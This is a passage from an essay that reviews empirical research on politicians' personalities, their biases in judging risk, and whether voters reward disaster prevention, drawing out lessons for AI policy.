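| Psychopathy | +4.2 | 0.086 |
| Machiavellianism | +0.8 | 0.749 |
| Agreeableness | −0.7 | 0.780 |
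| Narcissism | −2.0 | 0.444 |
| Emotional stability | −2.2 | 0.330 |
| Extraversion | −4.6 | 0.018 |

Conscientiousness, which most people would want in a leader, has the largest positive association with electoral success. The result for psychopathy is weak, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.9 points and is therefore compatible with no association. With eight traits tested, roughly one would have a p-value below 0.1 by chance. The psychopathy association was also weaker when Nai measured electoral success in other ways, or adjusted for region and economic performance. *Disagreeable narcissists, extroverted psychopaths, and elections* (Nai, 2019), which introduced the dataset using 124 candidates, links success to conscientiousness and openness but mentions no dark trait in its summary of what wins votes.

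Another reason to doubt that elections favor psychopathy is that the 4.2 points come from comparing candidates who are alike in every other trait, and real candidates are not. In Nai's data, candidates one point higher in psychopathy were typically almost 0.4 points lower in both conscientiousness and openness, which seem to attract votes. A rough calculation from the published correlations that takes all eight traits together puts the more psychopathic candidate about 1.3 points ahead. This smaller number is more relevant to adverse selection because voters can't choose a candidate's traits separately.

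Narcissism made no clear difference overall, but it was associated with better results for right-wing candidates. Nai tested about forty combinations of a trait with some other characteristic, so this association could easily be due to chance.

The ratings are the biggest weakness. Experts who have never met a candidate can only rate the candidate's reputation. Nai also contacted them a day or two after the vote, when they would usually have known who won. A winner may look disciplined and bold simply for having won, and a loser may look disorganized for having lost. Nai found that the associations did not differ between winners and losers, but this is only mildly reassuring. If experts think better of everyone who did well, including a close runner-up, the same false associations could appear in both groups.

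Nai rated only the two or three leading candidates in each election. The study leaves out people who never ran or who lost a party contest years earlier, so it cannot show whether dark traits lead people into politics or help them rise within a party.

### Strongmen and their supporters

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used a larger version of the same dataset, with 157 candidates in 81 elections. They compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, among them Putin, Trump, Erdoğan, Orbán and Modi, with the other 143 candidates. The autocrats averaged 3.05 out of 4 on psychopathy, against 2.15 for the rest. They also scored higher on narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18). The gaps were smaller, but remained, when the comparison was limited to other right-wing candidates, who averaged 2.55 on psychopathy.

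The comparison is somewhat circular, though. Nai and Toros chose the 14 leaders because observers often describe them as autocrats, and note that they share a bellicose style and threaten their opponents. Experts who know a leader for threatening opponents will naturally rate that leader as callous. Nai and Toros also included only autocrats who had already gained national power, leaving out Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders, so the study can't show that dark traits helped the 14 win. Emmanuel Macron also scored above 3.5 on narcissism, so high scores aren't limited to strongmen.

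Leaders with dark traits might also affect policy indirectly, by making voters more hostile to the other side. *Ripping the public apart?* (Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined expert ratings of 91 candidates with surveys of about 34,000 voters after 40 elections. It measured how much more warmly each voter felt toward their own party's leader than toward the others. Overall, this gap was no wider among voters whose own candidate had darker traits. It was wider only when those voters' views were also very close to the candidate's. The personality of the candidate a voter most disliked made little difference.

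Nai and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether dark leaders make their closest supporters more hostile or hostile voters are drawn to dark leaders. If the leaders do cause the hostility, they could make it harder to pass any bill that needs votes from both parties, including one on AI. But the researchers studied feelings about leaders and did not examine votes in a legislature.

### Able politicians in Sweden

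*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that politicians in Sweden are more able than average. The study covered more than 200,000 people who ran for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. Its finding contradicts some economic models, which predict that politics attracts less able people because capable people earn more elsewhere and so give up more by entering it.

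For men born between 1951 and 1980, the data also included scores from the tests that the Swedish military gave almost every man at 18 or 19. One was a written test of general intelligence. The other was an interview with a psychologist, who judged each man's leadership potential from his social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Only men with at least middling intelligence scores had the interview. Unlike Nai's experts, the psychologists judged the men before most of these careers had begun, so they could not know who would win.

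Average scores on the Swedish military's intelligence and leadership tests rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the population on both tests, which would put the average mayor ahead of roughly three-quarters of Swedish men. Their scores matched those of chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, who earn considerably more. Women did not take the tests, but a measure of earning power that covers both sexes showed the same pattern.

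The family that politicians grew up in explains only a minority of their lead over the population in leadership and intelligence scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The politicians' lead over their siblings was 78% as large as their lead over the population on leadership, and 70% as large on intelligence. Councillors' fathers were also spread almost evenly across the income scale, whereas doctors' fathers were much more often rich.

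This is good evidence against one kind of adverse selection, in which politics attracts people who are bad at demanding jobs. We can infer much less from it about dark traits. The interview may have screened out some unstable or immature young men, but a charming manipulator might have done well in it, and his intelligence would make him more dangerous. The tests also didn't measure whether someone takes distant risks seriously. Nai and Toros cite a study in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility, but the politicians were describing themselves, and dishonest ones have a strong incentive to claim to be honest.

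Conditions in Sweden may also be unusually favorable. Parties choose the candidates and their order on the ballot, taxpayers fund most campaigning, and most local candidates spend less than $600 on their own campaigns. American candidates typically have to raise far more money and promote themselves, which might attract a different sort of person, though the Swedish registers can't show whether it does.

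### When a leader dies in office

Even if dark traits were common among leaders, they would affect policy only if it mattered who was in charge. This is hard to test, since leaders often lose power because of a recession or a war, so conditions change along with the leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to these conditions.

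Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough economic data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Under Mao, for instance, China's economy grew by 1.7% a year, and after his death by 5.9%. One case could be a coincidence, but growth changed more around the 57 deaths than it usually did in the same countries. On average, the deaths neither raised nor lowered growth, which is what one would expect if some successors were better than the leaders they replaced and others were worse. Jones and Olken estimated that replacing a leader with one who was one standard deviation better would raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

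The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. It was particularly strong where no political parties or legislature constrained the ruler. Jones and Olken detected no effect among the 22 democratic leaders who died, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. They also found no unusual changes in armed conflict, which is closer to catastrophic risk than growth is. Wars are rare, however, and they warn that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

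Two other economists, Easterly and Pennings, dispute the contrast between autocracies and democracies. In *Leader Value Added*, they estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and could distinguish few of them from chance. Leaders in autocracies were no more likely to stand out than those in democracies. Easterly and Pennings also found that growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless as a measure of the leader's contribution, which is a good reason to be cautious about the figures for Mao.

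Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, instead measured how well the identity of the leader accounted for economic growth, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times and measured again. If leaders made no difference, the real order should fit no better than the shuffled ones. It fit better, and the difference was larger in autocracies. Overall, the evidence still suggests that individual rulers matter more where institutions are weak, but less strongly than Jones and Olken's results alone.

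For AI, this suggests paying more attention to the character of a ruler in Beijing than to that of a member of Congress. Replacing Marsh with someone kinder would change only one of 435 votes in the House. A president's character is harder to dismiss, because an AI bill may depend on the president's signature. Economic growth depends on millions of people, so a democratic leader could affect AI policy without measurably affecting growth. Berry and Fowler found something similar among American governors, who influenced spending and crime but not their states' overall prosperity. But personality can't explain everything a president does. President Trump's position on AI risk shifted several times in the fall of 2026, though his character presumably didn't change.

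### The heads of AI companies

Voters do not choose the people who run AI companies, so evidence from elections has little bearing on how they got there. Research on business is more relevant, but the results are mixed. Nai cites a study of more than 300 white-collar workers in which Boddy and colleagues found substantially higher levels of psychopathy in the upper corporate ranks, but Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance.

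That second result is only partly reassuring, because Berry and Fowler did not study decisions such as whether to delay a release by a month or listen to a worried engineer. Competitors and customers limit what a chief executive can do about profits, but they may leave much more freedom over decisions of that kind.

Good character might not be enough to stop a race either. In the race described earlier, when the risk of losing control was 10%, a purely selfish developer raced whatever its rival did. A developer who valued the rival's gains as highly as its own would hold back if the rival did too, because together they would get 120 instead of 108. If the rival raced, they would get 108 either way, so even the generous developer would have no reason to hold back. A well-meaning chief executive who thinks a rival would misuse superintelligence also has a reason to race.

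Nobody appears to have published a study comparing reliable personality measurements of AI company heads with their decisions about safety. Ratings by outside experts would have the same weakness as Nai's, since people who dislike a company's products may also dislike its chief executive. Ratings that former colleagues made years earlier would be better. But too few people run the leading companies to separate the effects of personality from those of money, competition and beliefs about the technology.

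### Screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that people cannot easily cheat, and using them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, mentions in *Risks from malevolent actors* the idea of making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies. It adds that there has been very little work on the problem.

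There is no test for psychopathy yet that a manipulative person can't fake. A clever liar can give false answers on a questionnaire or in an interview. Former colleagues might give a more accurate account, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Althaus and Baumann think brain scans might eventually be harder to fake, though researchers would have to develop them largely by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from successful, undiagnosed ones.

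If dangerous people are rare, even a good test will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for senior posts at AI companies and 20 of them, or 2%, are dangerous. A test that correctly flags 90% of the dangerous applicants and correctly clears 90% of the others would flag 18 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones, so only 16% of those flagged would be dangerous. It would also clear two dangerous applicants, who might then be trusted more because they had passed. If the test were right only 70% of the time for both groups, it would flag 14 dangerous people and 294 harmless ones, and fewer than 5% of those flagged would be dangerous.

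Whether this is acceptable depends on the job. In the first case, the company still has 882 harmless applicants to choose from, so it may lose little by turning away everyone the test flags. The 98 people it wrongly rejects would object, especially if the result became public. The company could instead investigate flagged applicants further, as in a security clearance, where investigators talk to former spouses, colleagues and neighbors. A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged group to about 16 dangerous people and 10 harmless ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, and someone who can fool one psychologist can probably fool another.

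A compulsory test would be much worse in elections, because a wrong result would take away the voters' choice as well as the candidate's. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a government could also falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths. The danger is greatest in autocracies, where a leader's character probably matters most and the leader would appoint the testers.

Limiting what one person can do is a more promising remedy because it does not require anyone to diagnose that person. Althaus and Baumann count the separation of powers and democracy among the measures that already help. But such limits also restrain good leaders. Jones and Olken observe that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous economic policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. Similarly, a board that can overrule a reckless chief executive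 can also overrule one who wants to delay a dangerous model.

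## Experiments and surveys with politicians: how officeholders judge risk

Limits on a leader's power don't help when the people who could overrule the leader make the same mistake. Psychologists have documented many errors of judgment in the general public. Politicians might be less prone to them, since they have advisers and make decisions for a living, but until about ten years ago hardly anyone had tested whether they are.

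Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave four decision tasks to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to citizens of those countries. The politicians answered on a tablet or laptop during hour-long interviews (two of the researchers in Good Authority, *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, 2018). The citizens answered online. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to common errors as everyone else, but the detailed results in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* are more mixed.

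| Task | Answer counted | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak, described in lives saved | Took the gamble | 41% | 36% |
| Disease outbreak, described in deaths | Took the gamble | 80% | 71% |
| Disappointing loan program | Voted to extend it | 84% | 71% |
| Economic plan | Kept the plan labeled as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Community center | Average sum needed to accept a longer wait | $14.31 million | $14.63 million |

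The number of politicians ranged from 154 for the disease task to 382 for the loan program, and about two-thirds of those 382 were Belgian. At least 1,500 citizens answered each task.

### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording changes people's choices even though the outcomes stay the same. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*, print the full text of the disease task, in which participants choose between two programs to fight an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. In one version, program A saves 200 people, while program B has a 33% chance of saving all 600 and a 66% chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under program A, while program B has a 33% chance that nobody dies and a 66% chance that all 600 do.

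Although the two versions have the same outcomes, describing those outcomes as deaths raised the share of politicians who gambled on program B by 39 percentage points, compared with 35 points for citizens. This is the clearest of the four results, and it shows that experience in office does little to prevent this error.

Talk of deaths doesn't push AI policy in any one direction, though. Suppose Ellen Marsh sees a testing rule as a small but certain loss, and having no rule as a gamble that will probably turn out well. Talk of deaths would then make her more willing to gamble and vote no. If she instead sees the rule as the gamble, because it might let China take the lead, the same talk could move her to vote yes.

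Sheffer and Loewen also found that, among 139 of these politicians, those who were more confident of re-election than their last result justified chose program B more often. The link was not statistically significant in a further analysis that accounted for who won the next election.

### Money already spent

People make the sunk-cost error when they continue with something because of what they have already put into it rather than what it will bring in future. In the test, a government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and expected to get it all back. After five years it was either $50 million or $200 million short. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million for one more year, and projected that this would recover the whole shortfall and the new money.

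Politicians voted for the extension more often than citizens in all three countries, and the overall gap of 13 points is too large to be due to chance. But this wasn't obviously a mistake. The department said that spending $100 million would return either $150 million or $300 million, and anyone who believed that should have voted yes, however much the program had already lost.

If past losses were driving the votes, support for the extension would probably also have been higher when the losses were larger. But 86% of politicians supported it when the program was $50 million short and 81% when it was $200 million short, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that politicians are more willing than citizens to keep a struggling program going, perhaps because they trust government departments more.

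That willingness could still lead lawmakers to keep subsidizing data centers that no longer make sense, or to keep funding an AI safety agency that catches no problems. Which is more likely depends on what the government has already started.

### Keeping what is there

Status-quo bias is a preference for an option merely because it is already in place. The researchers offered two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each. They told some people that the first plan was current policy and others that the second was. Among politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when told it was current policy, but only 34% did when told the 5% plan was. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%.

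The status quo label clearly matters to both politicians and citizens. Sheffer and colleagues say that politicians favor the status quo more than citizens do, but the overall difference of three points could easily be due to chance. The difference comes mostly from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens kept the current plan. In Belgium the figures were 64% and 65%. Some of this preference may be sensible, since changing course takes effort and an existing policy has at least been shown to be possible.

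Stressing accountability did not remove politicians' status quo bias. Sheffer's *Supplementary Information for “Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias”* compares politicians who read a version that stressed accountability with those who did not. Men kept the current plan less often under accountability (62% versus 74%), but women kept it more often (72% versus 60%). Only 132 women took part, so this gender difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

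Of the four tasks, the one on status-quo bias has the clearest lesson for AI. In Congress, the bias favors doing nothing, which delays the first AI rules. In California, which already has AI rules, it should make lawmakers reluctant to repeal them, including the bad ones.

### Waiting for something better

Short-termism means giving too little weight to later costs and benefits when making policy. To measure patience, researchers offered each person a choice between $10 million in six months to build a community center and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. They raised the larger sum in steps from $11 million to $25 million and recorded the first amount for which the person would wait.

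On average, the politicians studied by Sheffer and colleagues needed slightly less money to wait than citizens did. That makes them slightly more patient, though the difference is within the margin of error. The abstract says only that politicians' time preferences were "distinct", while Good Authority says that politicians discount the future at least as steeply as citizens do, which the averages don't support. In Belgium, politicians and citizens both averaged $14.03 million. Canadian politicians were more patient than citizens ($13.81 million against $14.85 million) and Israeli politicians were less patient ($16.64 million against $15.80 million), but the samples included only 52 Canadian and 29 Israeli politicians.

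All of these people were fairly impatient. Someone who would wait an extra 18 months for a project only if it were worth $14.3 million instead of $10 million is discounting the future by about 27% a year. At that rate, a disaster ten years away counts for about one-eleventh as much as the same disaster today. Nobody tested delays that long, and people may discount lives differently from community centers. If they discount both at the same rate, officials would regulate distant harms too little. Discounting would matter much less for an official who expected serious trouble from AI within a year.

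The averages leave out people whose answers were inconsistent, such as anyone who would wait for $12 million but not for $14 million. This removed half the citizens but only 30% of the politicians. The difference could mean that politicians reason more carefully, or just that people concentrate better with an interviewer in the room.

Politicians who read that an election would take place during the wait asked for about $0.6 million more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians in safe seats reacted more strongly than those in danger of losing, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of voters caused short-termism.

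Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, ran a larger test with more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada. They asked the politicians to consider a busy bridge that was falling apart. The council could patch it up in a few months and get ten more years out of it, or spend five years building a new one that would last at least 60. In each of the three years of the survey, most politicians chose the new bridge. Support fell by 12 points when the researchers described longer commutes and frustrated residents in more detail. How soon the politician faced an election made no detectable difference.

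Politicians' choices were more strongly linked to their beliefs about voters. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters look further ahead. These beliefs may not have caused the choices, since patient politicians may assume that voters are patient too. But if the beliefs did influence the choices, telling politicians that voters care about prevention could change how some of them vote.

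These results count against the idea that politicians can't plan beyond the next election. They are less reassuring about AI, because everyone agrees that a crumbling bridge will eventually fail, while Marsh would have to annoy a local employer to prevent something that might never happen. Canadian local politicians also usually win re-election, so they may have had little to fear from angry drivers.

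### Big numbers and good stories

In 2017, 211 council members from the larger Dutch municipalities and 260 students took part in an experiment on two other errors. One was scope neglect, which means giving too little weight to how many people a harm would affect. Some council members read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their municipality, which is about average for a place of that size. Others read that 53 were, which would be a record. Both groups rated the problem about equally important (4.88 and 4.75 on a six-point scale) and set aside similar budgets.

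When asked directly, the same politicians said that the budget should reflect the difference between 23 and 53 people. They seem to have neglected scope because each had seen only one number, with nothing to compare it to. Students did give significantly different answers for the two numbers, but the gap between students and politicians was not itself significant.

If this carries over to disasters, an official who hears about one AI risk at a time might be about as worried by an accident that could kill a thousand people as by one that could kill a billion. The largest risks would then get too little regulation and some small ones too much. Presenting several risks side by side in a briefing might help.

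The other error was the conjunction error, in which people rate two things together as likelier than one of them alone. The Dutch experiment tested for it in three ways:

- **A woman called Vera.** Participants ranked how likely it was that Vera was a bank employee, an active feminist, or both. Of 186 politicians, 72% ranked "both" above at least one of the others, which can't be right. But four of the six possible rankings contain this error, so people answering at random would make it 67% of the time.
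- **An earthquake.** Politicians gave an earthquake in the province of Groningen a higher probability than a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. The difference was only just significant. Gas extraction causes Groningen's earthquakes, so some politicians may not have thought of them as natural.
- **Newspaper headlines.** Politicians thought their municipality was less likely to make national headlines because of a terrorist attack than to make them for any reason. That is correct, and the students also got it right.

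This is weak evidence that politicians make the conjunction error. If they do, a detailed story about a cult that uses a chatbot to grow a particular virus could seem more likely to them than the vaguer claim that AI will help cause some disaster. They might then write strict rules against the disaster in the story and neglect other disasters.

### From a questionnaire to a vote

Politicians risk nothing when they fill in a questionnaire, so the errors they make there may not affect how they vote. Canadian and Belgian members of parliament usually vote with their party, so one member's mistake may have no effect unless the party's leaders make it too.

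Good Authority shows how hard it is to find these errors in real politics. In 2017, during congressional Republicans' failed attempt to repeal Obamacare, President Trump reportedly asked senators, "How can we not do this after promising it for years?" The two researchers suggest that this was sunk-cost thinking. But they also mention that Republicans may have believed in repeal or feared their donors, and voters may punish a party at the next election for breaking a promise.

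Advisers and committees might correct individual errors, but only if their members don't all make the same one. As with voters, adding members reduces the effect of random errors but makes shared ones worse. Suppose each of 21 committee members has a 40% chance of misjudging a bill, independently of the others. A majority will then be wrong only about 17% of the time. If a misleading briefing raises each member's chance of error to 60%, a majority will be wrong about 83% of the time.

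Committee members are likely to share framing effects because they all read the same briefing. A hearing might help if one witness described the outcomes in terms of lives saved and another described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. But discussion takes time, which politicians often lack, and it can push a divided group further apart.

### What local officials thought about AI

While the experiments used scenarios about diseases, loans and bridges, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked officials about AI in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and another 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

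These officials were concerned about AI's effects over the period 2025–2050. 83% expected it to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought it would make a war between great powers more likely. More than half expected it to weaken American democracy. They were more hopeful about transport and about innovation, which 62% expected to increase.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Over the two surveys, 80% backed stricter data privacy rules and 72% backed rules to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Smaller majorities wanted stronger antitrust rules and checks for bias in hiring software. Most opposed a universal basic income.

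Expectations of particular harms did not change significantly between the surveys, so no single new fear explains the increased support for regulation. But the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so they cannot say how many individuals changed their minds.

Republicans and Democrats expected mostly similar harms, but Republicans were less supportive of most of the proposed rules. This difference fits better with a real disagreement about how much government should do, or with loyalty to a party line, than with one party failing to see the danger.

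Some 54% of the officials also said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Officials who don't expect to make such decisions have little reason to study the subject, much as Downs argued about voters.

The researchers' list of 17 effects didn't include people losing control of AI, so the survey can't show whether the officials took that possibility seriously. The answers are also more than three years old, and Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for state or federal politicians. County commissioners who wanted AI rules in 2023 couldn't vote on federal law, and members of Congress, who can, face much heavier lobbying.

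## Election results and voter experiments: is prevention rewarded?

Local officials who want AI rules and members of Congress who could pass them all need votes. Some argue that leaders neglect prevention because nobody sees the disasters it averts. That argument depends on how voters behave, and natural disasters offer a way to test it, because governments spend money both before and after floods and storms, and voters can respond at the next election.

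### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and found that Americans reward disaster relief but not preparedness. For almost every US county, they collected the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

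Counties differ in many ways besides disaster spending, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself in other elections, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. In effect, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more disaster money than usual.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote, and one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Judging by the published margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending could have changed the vote by anywhere from −0.6 to +0.1 points. A reward as large as the one for relief is therefore very unlikely, but voters could be ignoring preparedness or slightly punishing it.

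Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but money for shared needs such as clearing debris had no detectable effect on votes. People may simply have been grateful for a check. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward measures such as a grant to strengthen their own roof.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but they found no sign that voters remember only the last few months. Results were similar whether they counted spending from only the final year or from all three years. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, which suggests that the problem wasn't voters crediting the wrong president. The biggest projects did no better than small ones.

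### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much the unrewarded spending was worth:

1. Where preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 1% more preparedness prevented about $49.4 million of it.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million.
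4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar within one cycle.
5. Flood defenses keep working for longer than that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 6% wear and 4% interest a year, each four-year cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives $7.37/1.48 + $7.37/1.48² + … = $7.37/0.48, or about $15.

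This estimate is less certain than it looks. The margin of error in the first step alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. The second step also counts damage in every county, but about two-thirds of counties received no preparedness money in a typical cycle, so a 1% increase would add nothing there.

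### What the voters knew

Voters may have failed to reward preparedness programs they would have liked because they didn't know about them. A family remembers getting a relief check, but few people could say who paid for a drainage channel. Healy and Malhotra could not test this explanation because they had no data on news coverage.

The apparent reward for relief may also partly reflect which counties received it. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for that earlier vote, but if officials also favored counties where support for the party was already growing, the estimate would overstate how many votes relief won.

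Voters may reward prevention more when it is publicized. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness and involved businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9% more favorable to Democrats in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

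In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) told people what a politician had done, so that ignorance of the politician's actions would not affect the results. Their 2021 survey of 2,932 people found that most Americans preferred prevention to relief. A follow-up in 2023, after worry about Covid had faded, found the same preference.

Each respondent rated four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had or had not increased spending on prevention or on relief. Respondents read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

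People may give noble answers to a survey, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that these views were real. Before the survey distinguished prevention from relief, 30% of respondents mentioned prevention in their own words and 33% mentioned relief. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislatures' general-election referendums on all subjects in a similar period. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73%, so this shows only that preparedness is about as popular as other measures that reach the ballot.

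These results are compatible with the county data if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey also defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which made it sound reliable, while real voters have to guess whether a program will prevent anything.

Politicians may be misjudging voters too. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want, but remain more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness. A legislator who expects no thanks for prevention has little reason to publicize it, so voters don't hear about it.

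### Prevention that works

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested whether evidence of success changes voters' judgments. In southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, 810 villagers each saw six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament and chose one from each pair. Hartmann randomly varied what the candidates had done about a recent flood.

| What villagers learned about the candidate | Change in support (percentage points) |
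|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Had a plan that limited the flood damage | +11 |
| Donated money to the village | +12 |
| Asked outside funders for help | +12 |
| Visited the flooded area | +16 |
| Had a conviction for buying votes | −17 |
| Had a conviction for embezzling aid | −24 |

Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued a successful plan about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters like effective preparedness but doubt that politicians' efforts will produce it.

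The second part of that conclusion doesn't follow so easily. The villagers saw both how hard a candidate had worked on a plan and whether it had limited the damage, so they didn't have to guess whether it worked. Doubts about success therefore can't easily explain why effort on preparedness was rewarded less. Hartmann also did not register the hypothesis about effectiveness before the experiment. The finding that people reward prevention that has been shown to work is more secure, at least where floods are common and everyone knows the facts.

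A Mexico City program that helped households cope with water shortages suggests that real voters can reward prevention too. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) compared how the vote changed in neighborhoods that received the program and in similar ones that did not. The party responsible for the program did better in the neighborhoods that received it, in elections for both president and governor. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez think one reason is that households came to depend less on poor water sources. If so, voters were rewarding an improvement they noticed every day, which is different from rewarding a party for preventing a disaster.

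California temporarily barred insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, but *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents. Incumbents gained modestly where few people had previously had trouble with their insurance, but not where such trouble was chronic. The study's explanation is that people who have lived with a problem for years don't reward a remedy they expect to be too weak or too brief.

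Voters can also encourage prevention by punishing leaders after disasters. *Floods and local incumbency disadvantage* estimates that floods in Chile cut incumbents' chances of winning at affected polling stations by 11.3% to 22%. In Colombia, *Weathering the Ballot Box* found that disasters reduced votes for incumbents, especially in the year before an election. In the American county data, the effect of damage was too small to detect. These punishments give leaders some reason to prepare, though perhaps less for disasters early in their term.

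### Impatience or distrust

People might oppose prevention because they would rather have money now than safety later. Or they might care about the future but doubt that the promised benefit will arrive.

Suppose a policy promises a benefit worth $100 in 20 years. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year would value it at about $55 today. Someone with no impatience might think that each new Congress has a 10% chance of canceling the policy. The policy would then have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of surviving ten Congresses, so this person would value the benefit at $35. A guarantee that no one could cancel the policy would raise the patient person's valuation to $100, but the impatient person's would still be at most $55.

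Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, tried to separate these motives with an experiment. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary reform of Social Security (the public pension system) that would impose costs in exchange for later benefits. Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future. Much of the decline came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether later politicians would keep their promises. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience mattered much.

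Writing in Good Authority, Jacobs and Matthews say the real hurdle may be that citizens don't trust politicians to deliver long-term benefits. If distrust is the main problem, rather than impatience, advocates of prevention can make the promise more believable instead of having to offer people something sooner. Jacobs and Matthews' later paper, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), argues that support for public investment depends partly on the institutions that would carry it out.

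Such distrust can be rational. Governments sometimes cancel programs and divert funds they had set aside for later, so a voter who discounts a 20-year promise may be drawing on experience.

One of Ellen Marsh's constituents might want protection from dangerous AI but doubt that federal testers would notice a dangerous model, or that the next president would let them stop it. Publishing test results and protecting the testers' funding might answer those doubts, but another frightening speech would not.

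### When democracies invest for the long term

Democracies sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Canada, for instance, agreed in 1997 to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, largely to build a fund for later retirees.

Jacobs argues that governments make such investments when three conditions hold. Politicians must feel secure enough electorally to risk annoying people. They must expect the policy to bring larger benefits in the long run. And institutions must prevent the groups it would burden from blocking it. Politicians with secure seats may still do nothing if the other two conditions aren't met.

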